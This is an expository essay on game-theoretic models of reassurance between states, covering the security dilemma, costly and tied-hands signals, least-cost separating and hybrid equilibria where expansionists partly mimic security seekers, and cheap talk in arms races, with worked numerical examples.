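# Mimicry of reassuring gestures by expansionist agents, and the cost needed to tell them from security seekers

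## Security seekers, expansionists and the problem of trust

A reassuring gesture is a conciliatory act or message by which one agent (the sender) tries to increase the trust of another (the receiver). For example, a state might pull troops back from a border, scrap a class of missiles or let foreign inspectors into its bases. A state that wants only to be safe has good reason to do such things, but so does a state that plans to expand and wants its neighbours to lower their guard first. An expansionist that makes the gesture to appear harmless is practising mimicry, and a receiver that cannot tell mimicry from sincere reassurance learns little from the gesture. Much of the theory therefore concerns how large a sacrifice must be before only harmless agents will make it, and whether they can bear a sacrifice that large.

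Nearly all of this theory comes from the study of international relations, and its agents are usually states. The models assume little about them except that each ranks a few outcomes and cannot observe the other's ranking.

### Two types of agent

The usual starting point is Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied to states. A group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If everyone stays at his post, they catch it and eat well. If one hunter runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Each hunter therefore ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as everyone cooperating, chasing a rabbit while the others hold their posts, everyone chasing rabbits, and holding his post while someone else chases a rabbit. For states, Jervis's corresponding outcomes are mutual disarmament, keeping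 arms while others disarm, an arms race, and disarming while others stay armed.

An agent with this ranking is a security seeker. An expansionist differs only in that it would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it, which gives it the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The names for the two types vary. Jervis wrote of status-quo powers and aggressors, Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, of benign and hostile types, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, of normal and bad types.

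Suppose a security seeker gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 2/3 for exploiting its partner, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 when its partner exploits it. An expansionist gets 1 for exploiting its partner and 2/3 for mutual cooperation. The other two payoffs are the same for both types. These are Yoder and Haynes's payoffs moved onto a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't change any player's choices. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

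Two security seekers: the stag hunt

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 2/3 |
| A defects | 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Two expansionists: the prisoner's dilemma

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

A security seeker does best by matching its partner. Against a cooperator, it gets 1 by cooperating and 2/3 by defecting; against a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting. In a single encounter, an expansionist does better by defecting whatever it expects its partner to do, since it gets 1 instead of 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/3 instead of 0 against a defector. A security seeker that knows it faces an expansionist also defects.

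### Why two security seekers may still fight

The problem of trust arises because a security seeker cannot see whether its partner is another security seeker or an expansionist that is sure to defect. Yoder and Haynes define trust as the probability that an agent assigns to its partner being a security seeker. The symbol t denotes this probability before any gesture.

Suppose that security seekers cooperate and expansionists defect. A security seeker that puts the probability of facing another security seeker at p can then expect:

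- from cooperating: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- from defecting: p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = 1/3 + p/3

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p ≥ 1/3 + p/3, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2, so the trust threshold is p* = 1/2. Suppose two security seekers meet, each with t = 0.4. Each values cooperating at 0.4 and defecting at about 0.47, so both defect without being greedy or reasoning badly. Each gets 1/3, but would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

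The threshold is a loss divided by the sum of that loss and a gain. The loss is what a cooperator loses, compared with defecting, if its partner defects (here 1/3 − 0). The gain is what a security seeker gains by cooperating, compared with defecting, if its partner cooperates (here 1 − 2/3). Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, derive the same formula as a minimum level of trust, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive it as a maximum level of mistrust.

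If the victim of exploitation got −1/3 instead of 0, the loss would double and the threshold would rise to 2/3. Jervis thought this loss contributes more to the problem than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and has great faith in his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

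Cooperation requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that A is a security seeker, but A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B is one. A defects out of fear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that B can foresee this and defects too, even if it trusts A completely. Conflict is still possible when trust is high on both sides, because an agent that expects its partner to defect, for whatever reason, does better by defecting. Yoder and Haynes set this possibility aside as unrealistic, arguing that players who trust each other would be unlikely to settle on the worse of two stable outcomes.

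Trust between states tends to stay low because arms that can defend one state can often be used to attack another. Jervis describes the security dilemma this way: many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy big enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British objected that a powerful German fleet could only be a weapon against them, while the Germans saw their own trade and colonies as vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

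Governments often fail to see the dilemma from the other side. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a would-be aggressor had cause to fear the treaty, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. A government that reasons this way will mistake a frightened neighbour's protest for evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis thought the British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate.

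### What a gesture does to trust

When a partner's trust is below the threshold, a security seeker and an expansionist have equal reason to raise it. Either type gets 1/3 when facing a distrustful security seeker. If the receiver comes to trust the sender and cooperates, a security seeker can get 1 by cooperating in return, and an expansionist can get 1 by exploiting the receiver. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, contrasts this with bargaining over a disputed asset, where a state gains by exaggerating how far its goals conflict with its rival's. In reassurance, states with hostile goals have reason to hide them, because they want to avoid opposition now and keep their capacity to exploit the receiver later.

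How much a gesture should change the receiver's trust depends on how often each type makes it. Take 100 senders, of whom 40 are security seekers and 60 are expansionists (t = 0.4). Suppose 90 per cent of the security seekers make the gesture and 30 per cent of the expansionists copy it. The receiver then sees 36 gestures from security seekers and 18 from expansionists. Two thirds of the 54 senders that made the gesture are security seekers, so the receiver's trust in them should rise from 0.4 to 0.67, which is enough for it to cooperate. Only 4 of the 46 senders that made no gesture are security seekers, so trust in them should fall to about 0.09.

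This is Bayesian updating, and the general rule is

trust after the gesture = t × s / (t × s + (1 − t) × m)

where s is the probability that a security seeker makes the gesture and m the probability that an expansionist does. What counts is the ratio of s to m. A gesture that every security seeker makes is worthless as evidence if every expansionist makes it as well.

The two frequencies were given in the example, but in a model they result from the agents' choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices and beliefs in which no agent could do better by changing its choices while the others keep theirs, and all beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, either by making the gesture or by staying silent, so observers learn nothing about a sender's type and trust stays at 0.4. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently. All 40 security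 seekers make the gesture and no expansionist does, so trust in a sender that makes it rises to 1.

A semi-separating equilibrium lies in between, with expansionists mimicking some of the time. If all 40 security seekers make the gesture and 40 of the 60 expansionists copy it, trust rises to 1/2, where the receiver is indifferent between cooperating and not. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find such an equilibrium in a model of two groups that meet repeatedly, with hostile senders copying a costly message just often enough to hold the receiver's belief at the threshold.

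### Sunk costs and tied hands

An expansionist can copy a costless gesture as easily as a security seeker can make it, so a gesture must carry a cost to distinguish the two. Yoder specifies that this cost must fall on a dishonest sender, while an honest one may in principle bear none.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by a domestic political audience. The distinction also applies to reassurance. Demolishing a missile base sinks a cost that the state bears whatever it does next, while signing a treaty with heavy penalties for cheating ties its hands.

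When a state ties its hands with a treaty that penalizes violations, a security seeker that intends to comply expects no penalty, while an expansionist that plans to break the treaty expects the full penalty. A sunk cost distinguishes the two types only if they differ in how costly the sacrifice is to them or in what they hope to gain by making it. Yoder argues that the most prominent reassuring signals are costly even to honest states, often because they leave the sender more exposed to attack, although an honest sender would seem to do better by tying its hands.

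*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the distinction to the economist Michael Spence's work in the 1970s and classifies costs by when they are incurred and whether they depend on what the sender does later. Sunk costs are immediate and unconditional, while tied-hands costs are later and conditional. The other two types are instalment costs, which are incurred later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which are incurred immediately but can be offset if the sender keeps its word. Actual signals usually combine these costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

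### From the security dilemma to signalling

Acemoglu and Wolitzky date the systematic study of the security dilemma to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield around 1950, and treat Jervis's work of the 1970s as the seminal contribution. Jervis's 1978 article already contained the beginnings of a signalling theory. He argued that if the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack, status-quo powers can behave in ways that aggressors will not, and so can recognise one another.

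Jervis also saw why this might fail. Aggressors want defences too, to guard one frontier while they attack across another. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French had with the Maginot Line. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their policies once France could no longer march into Germany. Germany had its own uses for the forts, so building them was hardly mimicry. But because both expansionists and security seekers build forts, an observer can learn little about a state's type from them. Doing without the means of attack is better evidence, but it is limited because leaders change their minds or lose office, and Jervis stressed that no government can bind its successors to the status quo.

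Fearon's work on costly signals in the 1990s gave political scientists a way to state the problem exactly, and Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd applied the idea to reassurance. Yoder and Haynes list the gestures that Glaser, Kydd and others proposed, which include cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in defensive technology. An expansionist loses more by making any of these gestures, because it gives up a capacity or an opportunity that it meant to use. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argued more generally that trustworthy agents can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above meet this condition within a single encounter. Either type loses 1/3 by cooperating with a defector. If the other side cooperates, a security seeker gains 1/3 by cooperating rather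 than defecting, while an expansionist loses 1/3.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that this helps in practice. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem". An insecure or distrustful state finds any gesture that would prove its good intentions too dangerous to make. When exploitation is difficult, an expansionist can behave well while it waits for a better opportunity. Kydd replies, using a two-round model, that some gestures between those too small to prove anything and those too dangerous to risk will always be acceptable to security seekers but not to expansionists.

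## How large a sacrifice expansionists will not copy

The simplest way to look for the gestures Kydd has in mind is to consider one sender making one gesture. At first, the receiver trusts the sender too little to cooperate. The sender chooses a gesture of size *a* (the number of missiles it scraps, for example), and the receiver then decides whether to cooperate.

Winning the receiver's trust is worth B_s to a security seeker and B_g to an expansionist (g for "greedy"). Both values are gains over the sender's payoff when the receiver stays on guard, which counts as 0. Each unit of the gesture costs a security seeker c_s and an expansionist c_g, so a gesture of a units costs them a × c_s and a × c_g.

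Suppose the receiver trusts senders that make a gesture of size *a* and no others. A security seeker will make it if B_s − a × c_s is at least 0, which means that *a* is no larger than B_s/c_s. An expansionist will refrain if B_g − a × c_g is at most 0, which means that *a* is no smaller than B_g/c_g. The gesture therefore separates the two types when

B_g/c_g ≤ a ≤ B_s/c_s

The left-hand side is the minimum separating cost, and it depends only on the expansionist: on how much it hopes to gain from the receiver's trust and how much each unit of the gesture hurts it. A security seeker can't lower this price by being sincere. The right-hand side is the most that a security seeker will give. The range between them is the separating window, and it exists only if

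c_s/B_s ≤ c_g/B_g

In words, each unit of the gesture must take away a smaller share of what trust is worth to a security seeker than of what it is worth to an expansionist. The receiver's initial trust, t, appears in neither condition, so the sacrifice needed to tell the two apart is the same whether expansionists make up 1% of senders or 99%.

Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to a security seeker and 1.5 to an expansionist, and each unit of the gesture lowers an expansionist's payoff by 1. The gesture must then be at least 1.5 units to keep expansionists from copying it. A security seeker will make a gesture that large only if its own loss per unit, c_s, is at most 2/3.

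| Cost per unit to a security seeker (c_s) | Largest gesture it will make | Separating window | What the cheapest proof costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | – |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | none | – |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 only | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.5 to 5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.5 upwards | 0 |

At c_s = 0.5, a security seeker can prove that it is not an expansionist, but the smallest sacrifice that would do so uses up three quarters of what trust is worth to it. At c_s = 0.8, it would have to give up 1.2 to gain 1, so it makes no sacrifice and the receiver remains wary.

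*How Wasteful is Signaling?*, a 2026 paper on signalling in general, defines a "waste ratio": the fraction of the payoff from proof without sacrifice that a sender loses by having to signal. For the smallest sacrifice that expansionists will not copy, the ratio is (B_g/B_s) × (c_s/c_g), or 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in the fourth row. The window closes exactly when the ratio passes 1. As the ratio rises towards that limit, the security seeker's gain from proving its intentions shrinks steadily to almost nothing.

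### Why an equal sacrifice fails

In the table's top row, the gesture requires the same sacrifice from both types, as it would if the sender simply burned money. An expansionist will give up as much as 1.5 for the receiver's trust and a security seeker only up to 1, so an expansionist would copy any gesture that a security seeker was willing to make. Only an expansionist would sacrifice between 1 and 1.5, but a receiver that understood this would not trust a sender that did, so the expansionist would have no reason to make the gesture either. A gesture that requires the same sacrifice from both types therefore cannot prove good intentions, however large it is.

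The two types are harder to separate when the expansionist gains more from being trusted. With the payoffs used earlier, each type gets 1/3 from a distrustful receiver and can get 1 from a trusting one, so trust is worth 2/3 to both. If both had to make the same sacrifice, exactly 2/3 would be just enough to separate them, though it would leave the security seeker no better off. If exploiting the receiver were worth 4/3 instead of 1, perhaps because the expansionist could seize and keep territory, trust would be worth 1 to the expansionist, one and a half times its worth to the security seeker, as in the table.

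A gesture that demands the same sacrifice from honest and dishonest agents can still tell them apart when the honest ones have more to gain from being trusted. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants a cooperative relationship to last.

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time may be in that position. Suppose the two sides meet twice with the original payoffs, and the receiver cooperates until someone exploits it. A security seeker gains 2/3 at each meeting, or 4/3 in all. An expansionist does best by cooperating at the first meeting, for a gain of 1/3, and exploiting the receiver at the second, for a gain of 2/3, or 1 in all. An equal sunk cost between 1 and 4/3 would therefore separate them. Separation fails again if one betrayal is profitable enough, as a successful surprise attack may well be.

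Otherwise the sacrifice has to hurt expansionists more, most obviously by removing the sender's means or chance to exploit the receiver. Suppose that any state that scraps a missile loses 0.5 in protection, and an expansionist loses another 0.5 because it had planned to attack with the missile. Then c_s = 0.5 and c_g = 1, and the window runs from 1.5 to 2. If the missile mainly protects its owner, so that the shared loss is 0.8 and the expansionist's extra loss is only 0.2, the expansionist's total loss is still 1, but there is no window. With these prizes, the loss that only expansionists feel must be at least half as large as the loss that both types feel. A large sacrifice can therefore reveal little about a state's intentions if most of what the state gives up is its own safety.

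Expansionists can still copy a gesture that security seekers lose nothing by making. Yoder considers a state that buys only defensive weapons when these are also the most efficient ones. A security seeker loses nothing by this, but all except the most extreme expansionists would do the same. Here c_g is also small, so only a very large gesture would deter mimicry, and one that large may not exist.

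### Spence's education signal

Economists first worked out this logic for job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) took the word "signal" from an earlier book by Jervis on international relations and used it for a visible trait that a person can change at a cost, such as education. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are. In the paper's example, Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2. Education level y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, and it does not affect productivity.

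Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker will get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. A Group II worker will get y* of education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly and confirms the employer's beliefs.

Spence called it a critical assumption that education costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, employers could not use it to judge productivity. Everyone might still get some education, because employers who take its absence as a sign of low productivity can require it. Diplomatic courtesies may persist in the same way when states read their omission as hostile.

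Reassurance is harder than Spence's case because his two groups gain equally from the higher wage, which is worth 1 more to either kind of worker. Some education requirement will therefore separate them whenever education costs Group II less than Group I. Had it cost Group II 0.8 per unit instead of 0.5, requirements between 1 and 1.25 would still have worked. In the table, no sacrifice separates the two types at a cost of 0.8, because the difference in cost must outweigh the expansionist's greater temptation.

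Even where a window exists, the available gestures may all fall outside it. Spence observed that if education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would not set Group II apart and three would be more than the distinction was worth to that group. Arms and territory are often lumpy too. If the window runs from 1.5 to 2 bases, a state that can close one base or three, but not two, has no gesture of the right size.

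A change in costs can also move the window beyond the largest gesture available. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss written apologies, which show that the writer cares partly because a good one takes effort. They predict that if language models make apologies equally easy for everyone, an apology will no longer distinguish sincere writers from insincere ones. If the models only halve everyone's effort, some difference will remain. In the example above, halving both c_s and c_g would move the window from between 1.5 and 2 to between 3 and 4. A security seeker's smallest convincing gesture would still have a total cost of 0.75, but it would have to be twice as large, and a gesture that large may not exist.

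### Why the cheapest proof should prevail

The window from 1.5 to 2 contains infinitely many possible equilibria. If receivers trust only senders that make a gesture of 1.9, security seekers will make one, at a cost of 0.95, and expansionists will not. This meets the definition of equilibrium. But Spence noted that raising the requirement improves "the quality of the sorting not one bit", and a gesture of 1.5 would identify security seekers just as well.

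The intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), is the best-known reason to expect security seekers to make the smallest sacrifice that separates them from expansionists. Under this criterion, a receiver who sees an unexpected gesture should rule out any type that could not possibly gain by making it.

Suppose receivers demand 1.9 and a sender offers 1.6. Even if the receiver were fully convinced, an expansionist would end up with 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, worse than the 0 it gets by doing nothing. A security seeker would end up with 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, better than the 0.05 it gets by meeting the demand. Only a security seeker could have reason to offer 1.6, so the receiver should accept it. The same argument rules out any demand above 1.5. It also rules out an equilibrium in which no sender offers anything and receivers are distrustful, because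 a security seeker could offer 1.6 and be believed.

In *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) describes the reasoning as an unspoken speech in which the sender argues that it would have no reason to make this gesture, or to give this speech, unless it were the type it claims to be. Economists call the resulting outcome the Riley equilibrium or the least-cost separating equilibrium.

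The argument is weaker when there are more than two types, such as when a moderate expansionist falls between the security seeker and the most aggressive type. A gesture rules out the most aggressive type only if that type would lose by making it even when the receiver takes it for a security seeker. But a moderate that makes this gesture can be sure only that the receiver will know it is not the most aggressive type, which may not justify the sacrifice. Wolitzky notes that a stricter test, known as D1, restores the result in Spence's model for any number of types. Under D1, the receiver attributes an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) applies the same test to a defender that burns money to impress a challenger, and again the defender burns just enough to prevent imitation.

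That paper also describes an arrangement that requires less sacrifice. A defender that could commit to a signalling rule before learning its own type would assign the sacrifice to whichever type was less likely. If most defenders wanted recognition, they would do nothing, and the rare other type would make the sacrifice. But this works only if the defender keeps to its commitment, since the rare type would later prefer to do nothing as well.

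### When silence would serve security seekers better

Proof is worthwhile only if it leaves a security seeker better off than silence would. If the receiver's trust is below its threshold, silence gets a security seeker 0, and the smallest sacrifice that proves its intentions gets it 0.25. If trust is above the threshold, silence can get it the full value of 1. But a receiver that expects gestures may treat silence as a sign of hostility, and the security seeker must then give up 0.75 to win trust that it could have had without any sacrifice.

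The comparison is less lopsided when receivers respond by degrees, for example by withdrawing more troops the more they trust the sender. Suppose a sender's share of the full benefit equals the probability the receiver assigns to its being a security seeker. At t = 0.4, if neither type signals, a security seeker gets 0.4 and an expansionist gets 0.6. The smallest sacrifice that proves a sender is a security seeker still leaves it with 0.25. Security seekers as a group would prefer a world without signals whenever t is above 0.25, which is 1 minus the waste ratio.

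Silence may not last, though. An expansionist would get slightly less than 0.6 from a gesture slightly larger than 0.9, even if the receiver were fully convinced, so it prefers to stay silent. A security seeker would get about 0.55 from the same gesture, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from silence. By Cho and Kreps's reasoning, the receiver should believe whoever makes the gesture, so every security seeker has reason to make it. Once they all do, however, the receiver takes any silent sender for an expansionist, and silence yields nothing. An expansionist will then sacrifice 0.9 for a benefit of 1.5. Security seekers have to raise the gesture to 1.5 to distinguish themselves, which leaves them with 0.25 instead of the 0.4 they got when everyone was silent.

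Spence found the same problem in the job market. If half of the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, Group I earns 1. Group II earns 2 but pays more than 0.5 for its education, which leaves it with less than 1.5, so both groups are worse off. Group II can gain from signalling only if it is a minority.

The example also shows a flaw in the intuitive criterion, which assumes that silence keeps the same meaning after security seekers abandon it, although their departure changes that meaning. Cho and Kreps credited this objection to Joseph Stiglitz and conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive". Zeng (2025) points out in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* that the criterion selects costly separation however rare the bad type is. At t = 0.99, it would have security seekers give up 0.75 to remove a doubt that was lowering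 their payoff by only 0.01.

Several economists have proposed rules that avoid this. Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite introduced the "undefeated equilibrium" in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, uses it to predict that workers will not signal when able workers are common enough to do better without signals. Zeng's own rule compares whole equilibria and, in games like Spence's, picks the best one for the type that gains most from being recognized. In the example, it predicts no signal when t is above 0.25 and a signal at the minimum separating cost when t is below. That prediction seems more believable, and it preserves the minimum separating cost in the cases that matter most to reassurance, where trust is low.

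The receiver, by contrast, can benefit from a separating gesture. A receiver that trusts everyone at t = 0.9 will meet an expansionist one time in ten, and the gesture would let it defend itself on those occasions. Perri finds a similar benefit in hiring when employers use the signal to put workers in the jobs that suit them. Signalling then raises total output, net of its cost, if able workers are scarce. If they are somewhat more common, they still signal, but this lowers net output. If they are more common still, they stop signalling.

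### Tied hands

The last row of the table describes tying hands, a gesture that costs an honest sender nothing. Suppose an expansionist values trust only because it can betray it. A treaty with a penalty of 1.5 for betrayal then removes the expansionist's reason to sign, while a security seeker keeps the full value of 1 instead of the 0.25 that the lowest sunk cost would leave it.

When the cost of a gesture is sunk, a security seeker looks for the smallest sacrifice that expansionists will not copy, but when the cost falls only on cheats, it has every reason to accept the largest penalty on offer. Fearon argued that where honest senders lose nothing by sending a strong signal, a limited one is a sign of weakness. By the same reasoning, a state that bargained for milder penalties when trying to reassure others would reveal itself as expansionist.

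Tied hands can also reassure a receiver without revealing the sender's type. In the original payoffs, an expansionist gains only 1/3 by exploiting a trusting partner instead of cooperating with it. If the penalty for breaking a treaty is larger than that, the expansionist prefers keeping the treaty both to breaking it and to mutual distrust, so it signs and complies. The receiver cannot tell which type it faces, because both act alike, but it can safely cooperate for as long as the penalty holds. A sunk cost does not provide this safety, because an expansionist that has incurred it has as much reason to exploit the receiver as before, unless the sacrifice also removed its means of doing so.

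Fearon compared the two kinds of cost in models of leaders who want to show that they will fight. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands made war more likely. No leader in either model bluffed by sending one of these signals and then failing to respond to a challenge. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not always rule it out in practice.

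What Quek calls a reducible cost falls between the two. A sender might deposit 1.5 with a third party, which returns the money once the sender has kept its word. An expansionist that plans to cheat expects to lose the whole deposit, while a security seeker loses only the use of the money for a time. The arrangement needs a third party that both sides trust, and rival states may not have one.

Tied hands would make most costly reassurance unnecessary if states could rely on them, but Fearon, like Jervis, doubted that leaders could bind their successors. Over long periods, sunk costs can therefore be "the only feasible options". Yoder argues that reassurance is usually long-term, especially for a rising state that must reassure others for as long as its power is growing.

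## When expansionists copy the gesture always or sometimes

A security seeker may have no sacrifice large enough to prove its intentions. In the running example, expansionists will copy any gesture smaller than 1.5, and a state that can spare only one old base may have nothing bigger than 0.6 or 0.9 to offer. The outcome then depends on how much the receiver already trusted the sender.

As before, trust is worth 1 to a security seeker and 1.5 to an expansionist, each unit of the gesture lowers their payoffs by 0.5 and 1 respectively, and the trust threshold p* is 0.5.

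### When the receiver would have trusted anyway

Suppose t = 0.6 and receivers trust only senders that make a gesture of 0.9. An expansionist gets 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 by copying it and 0 by making no gesture, so every expansionist copies it. A security seeker gets 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so it makes the gesture too. Receivers then see the same gesture from all 100 senders and learn nothing. Their trust stays at 0.6, above the threshold, so they cooperate.

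This pooling equilibrium exists for any gesture smaller than 1.5 whenever t ≥ p*. The receiver trusts the same 40 expansionists it would have trusted if nobody had made a gesture.

### When trust is too low

At t = 0.2, this arrangement is not stable. If all 80 expansionists copied the gesture, only 20 of the 100 gestures would be sincere, so receivers would ignore them and the expansionists would lose 0.9 and gain nothing. But if no expansionist copied the gesture, receivers would believe it, and any expansionist could gain 0.6 by copying it. A stable outcome must therefore have only some expansionists copying the gesture and only some receivers trusting it.

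Receivers are willing to trust some of the time and not the rest only if their trust after the gesture is exactly p*. This determines the proportion of expansionists that copy it, m:

t / (t + (1 − t)m) = p*, so m = t(1 − p*) / ((1 − t)p*)

When t = 0.2 and p* = 0.5, m is 0.25. Of the 80 expansionists, 20 copy the gesture made by the 20 security seekers, so half of the 40 gestures are sincere.

Likewise, expansionists are willing to copy the gesture some of the time only if they just break even by doing so. This determines the probability that receivers trust the gesture, r:

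r × B_g = a × c_g, so r = a × c_g / B_g

| Size of gesture (a) | Expansionists that copy it (m) | Receivers that trust it (r) | Security seeker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 60% | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 25% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |

When the gesture's size rises from 0.6 to 0.9, expansionists must give up more to copy it, but the same quarter of them still do. The share of receivers that trust the gesture rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

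Suppose the gesture has just grown and receivers have not yet adjusted. A 40 per cent chance of a prize of 1.5 is worth 0.6 to an expansionist, which is less than the 0.9 it must now give up, so expansionists stop copying. The gesture becomes more reliable, and more receivers act on it. Once 60 per cent of them do, copying breaks even again and expansionists return. They keep returning until half of the gestures are false, because receivers keep becoming more trusting until then. The larger gesture therefore makes receivers more likely to act on it, although each receiver still thinks the sender is as likely to be an expansionist as not. Mimicry stays at 25 per cent until the gesture reaches 1.5, where it can fall to zero.

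The amount of mimicry depends instead on t and the threshold p*. When p* is 0.5, there is one mimic for every security seeker, so 5 per cent of expansionists copy the gesture when t is 0.05 and 67 per cent do when t is 0.4. A receiver with more to lose has a higher threshold and meets fewer mimics. When p* is 2/3, there is one mimic for every two security seekers, and 12.5 per cent of expansionists copy the gesture when t is 0.2.

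Only security seekers gain from this equilibrium. Expansionists break even, and receivers do no better on average than if they had trusted nobody. Security seekers will take part only if r × B_s is at least a × c_s, which reduces to the condition for a separating window. If each unit cost them 0.8, a gesture of 0.9 would cost 0.72 and bring a 60 per cent chance of trust, worth only 0.6. Smaller gestures therefore help only security seekers that have a separating window but no gesture of the right size. At a unit cost of 0.5, a security seeker would gain 0.2 from a gesture of 1.6 if it were believed, compared with 0.15 from a gesture of 0.9.

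These figures assume that the sender can see whether the receiver trusts it before choosing how to act. Otherwise, a security seeker that expected only 40 per cent of receivers to cooperate would defect out of caution, and its gesture would no longer signal that it will cooperate.

This equilibrium can arise without anyone choosing at random. For example, a quarter of expansionists may always copy the gesture while the rest never do, and a receiver may trust partially, giving the sender 60 per cent of what full trust would bring. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) finds a similar effect when a declining state faces a rising one. Limited containment, short of war, reduces the rising state's incentive to feign cooperation.

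Biologists call this outcome a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, studied it in a game where a child begs from a parent that prefers to feed it only when it is needy. They simulated 1,000 random versions of the game, each from 1,000 random starting populations, and let the more successful strategies spread. Partly honest begging evolved more often in these games than fully honest begging did in a matching set of games where the signal was costly enough to support full honesty. It also evolved far more often when the child could choose between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. This is evidence against the expectation that senders will move up to the minimum separating cost whenever they can. States don't evolve by natural selection, but agents that learn by trial and error may well settle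 into a level of mimicry that more calculating agents would avoid.

### Words that cost nothing

As the gesture shrinks towards zero, the share of receivers that trust it does too. Kane and Zollman found that partial honesty seldom evolved when signals were almost costless. The limiting case is costless words, which economists call cheap talk. In the one-gesture model, they are useless when trust is below the threshold and unnecessary when it is above. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove that words also carry no information in their own model if every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate, because every type will use whichever words work best.

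*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that talk can still help when both sides talk and then both act. In its model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. A country whose cost is very low builds whatever the other does, which makes it an expansionist. The rest are security seekers, but the lower a country's cost, the less suspicion it takes to make it build.

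Without talk, fear can lead countries across the whole range of costs to build. Countries that are almost expansionists build because they might be facing an expansionist. Countries with slightly higher costs then have more builders to fear, so they build too, and so on. If low costs are common enough, as they are when all costs are equally likely, every country builds, however rare expansionists are.

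Now suppose each country first announces "Dove" or "Hawk". Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the countries with the highest costs say Dove and mean it, those with intermediate costs say Hawk, and those with the lowest costs, including all the expansionists, say Dove and build anyway. If both say Hawk, neither builds, because an expansionist would not have said Hawk. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, only those with the lowest costs build.

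Countries with middling costs say Hawk. This leads them into more arms races, but they learn exactly what the other side will do, and they value that certainty more than other countries do. Because they don't say Dove, the countries that do are more trustworthy, which stops fear from spreading. Expansionists prefer to say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent. Neither message directly harms the sender, but saying Hawk provokes every Dove to build. Yoder makes the general point that cheap talk is credible only when the receiver's response imposes this kind of indirect harm.

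This works only if expansionists are rare. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a country caught unarmed loses 2. Baliga and Sjöström's equations then give these results:

| Expansionists | Say Dove but build | Say Hawk | Say Dove and mean it | Meetings in which neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 80% | 66% |
| 0.27% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.07% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 95% | 90% |

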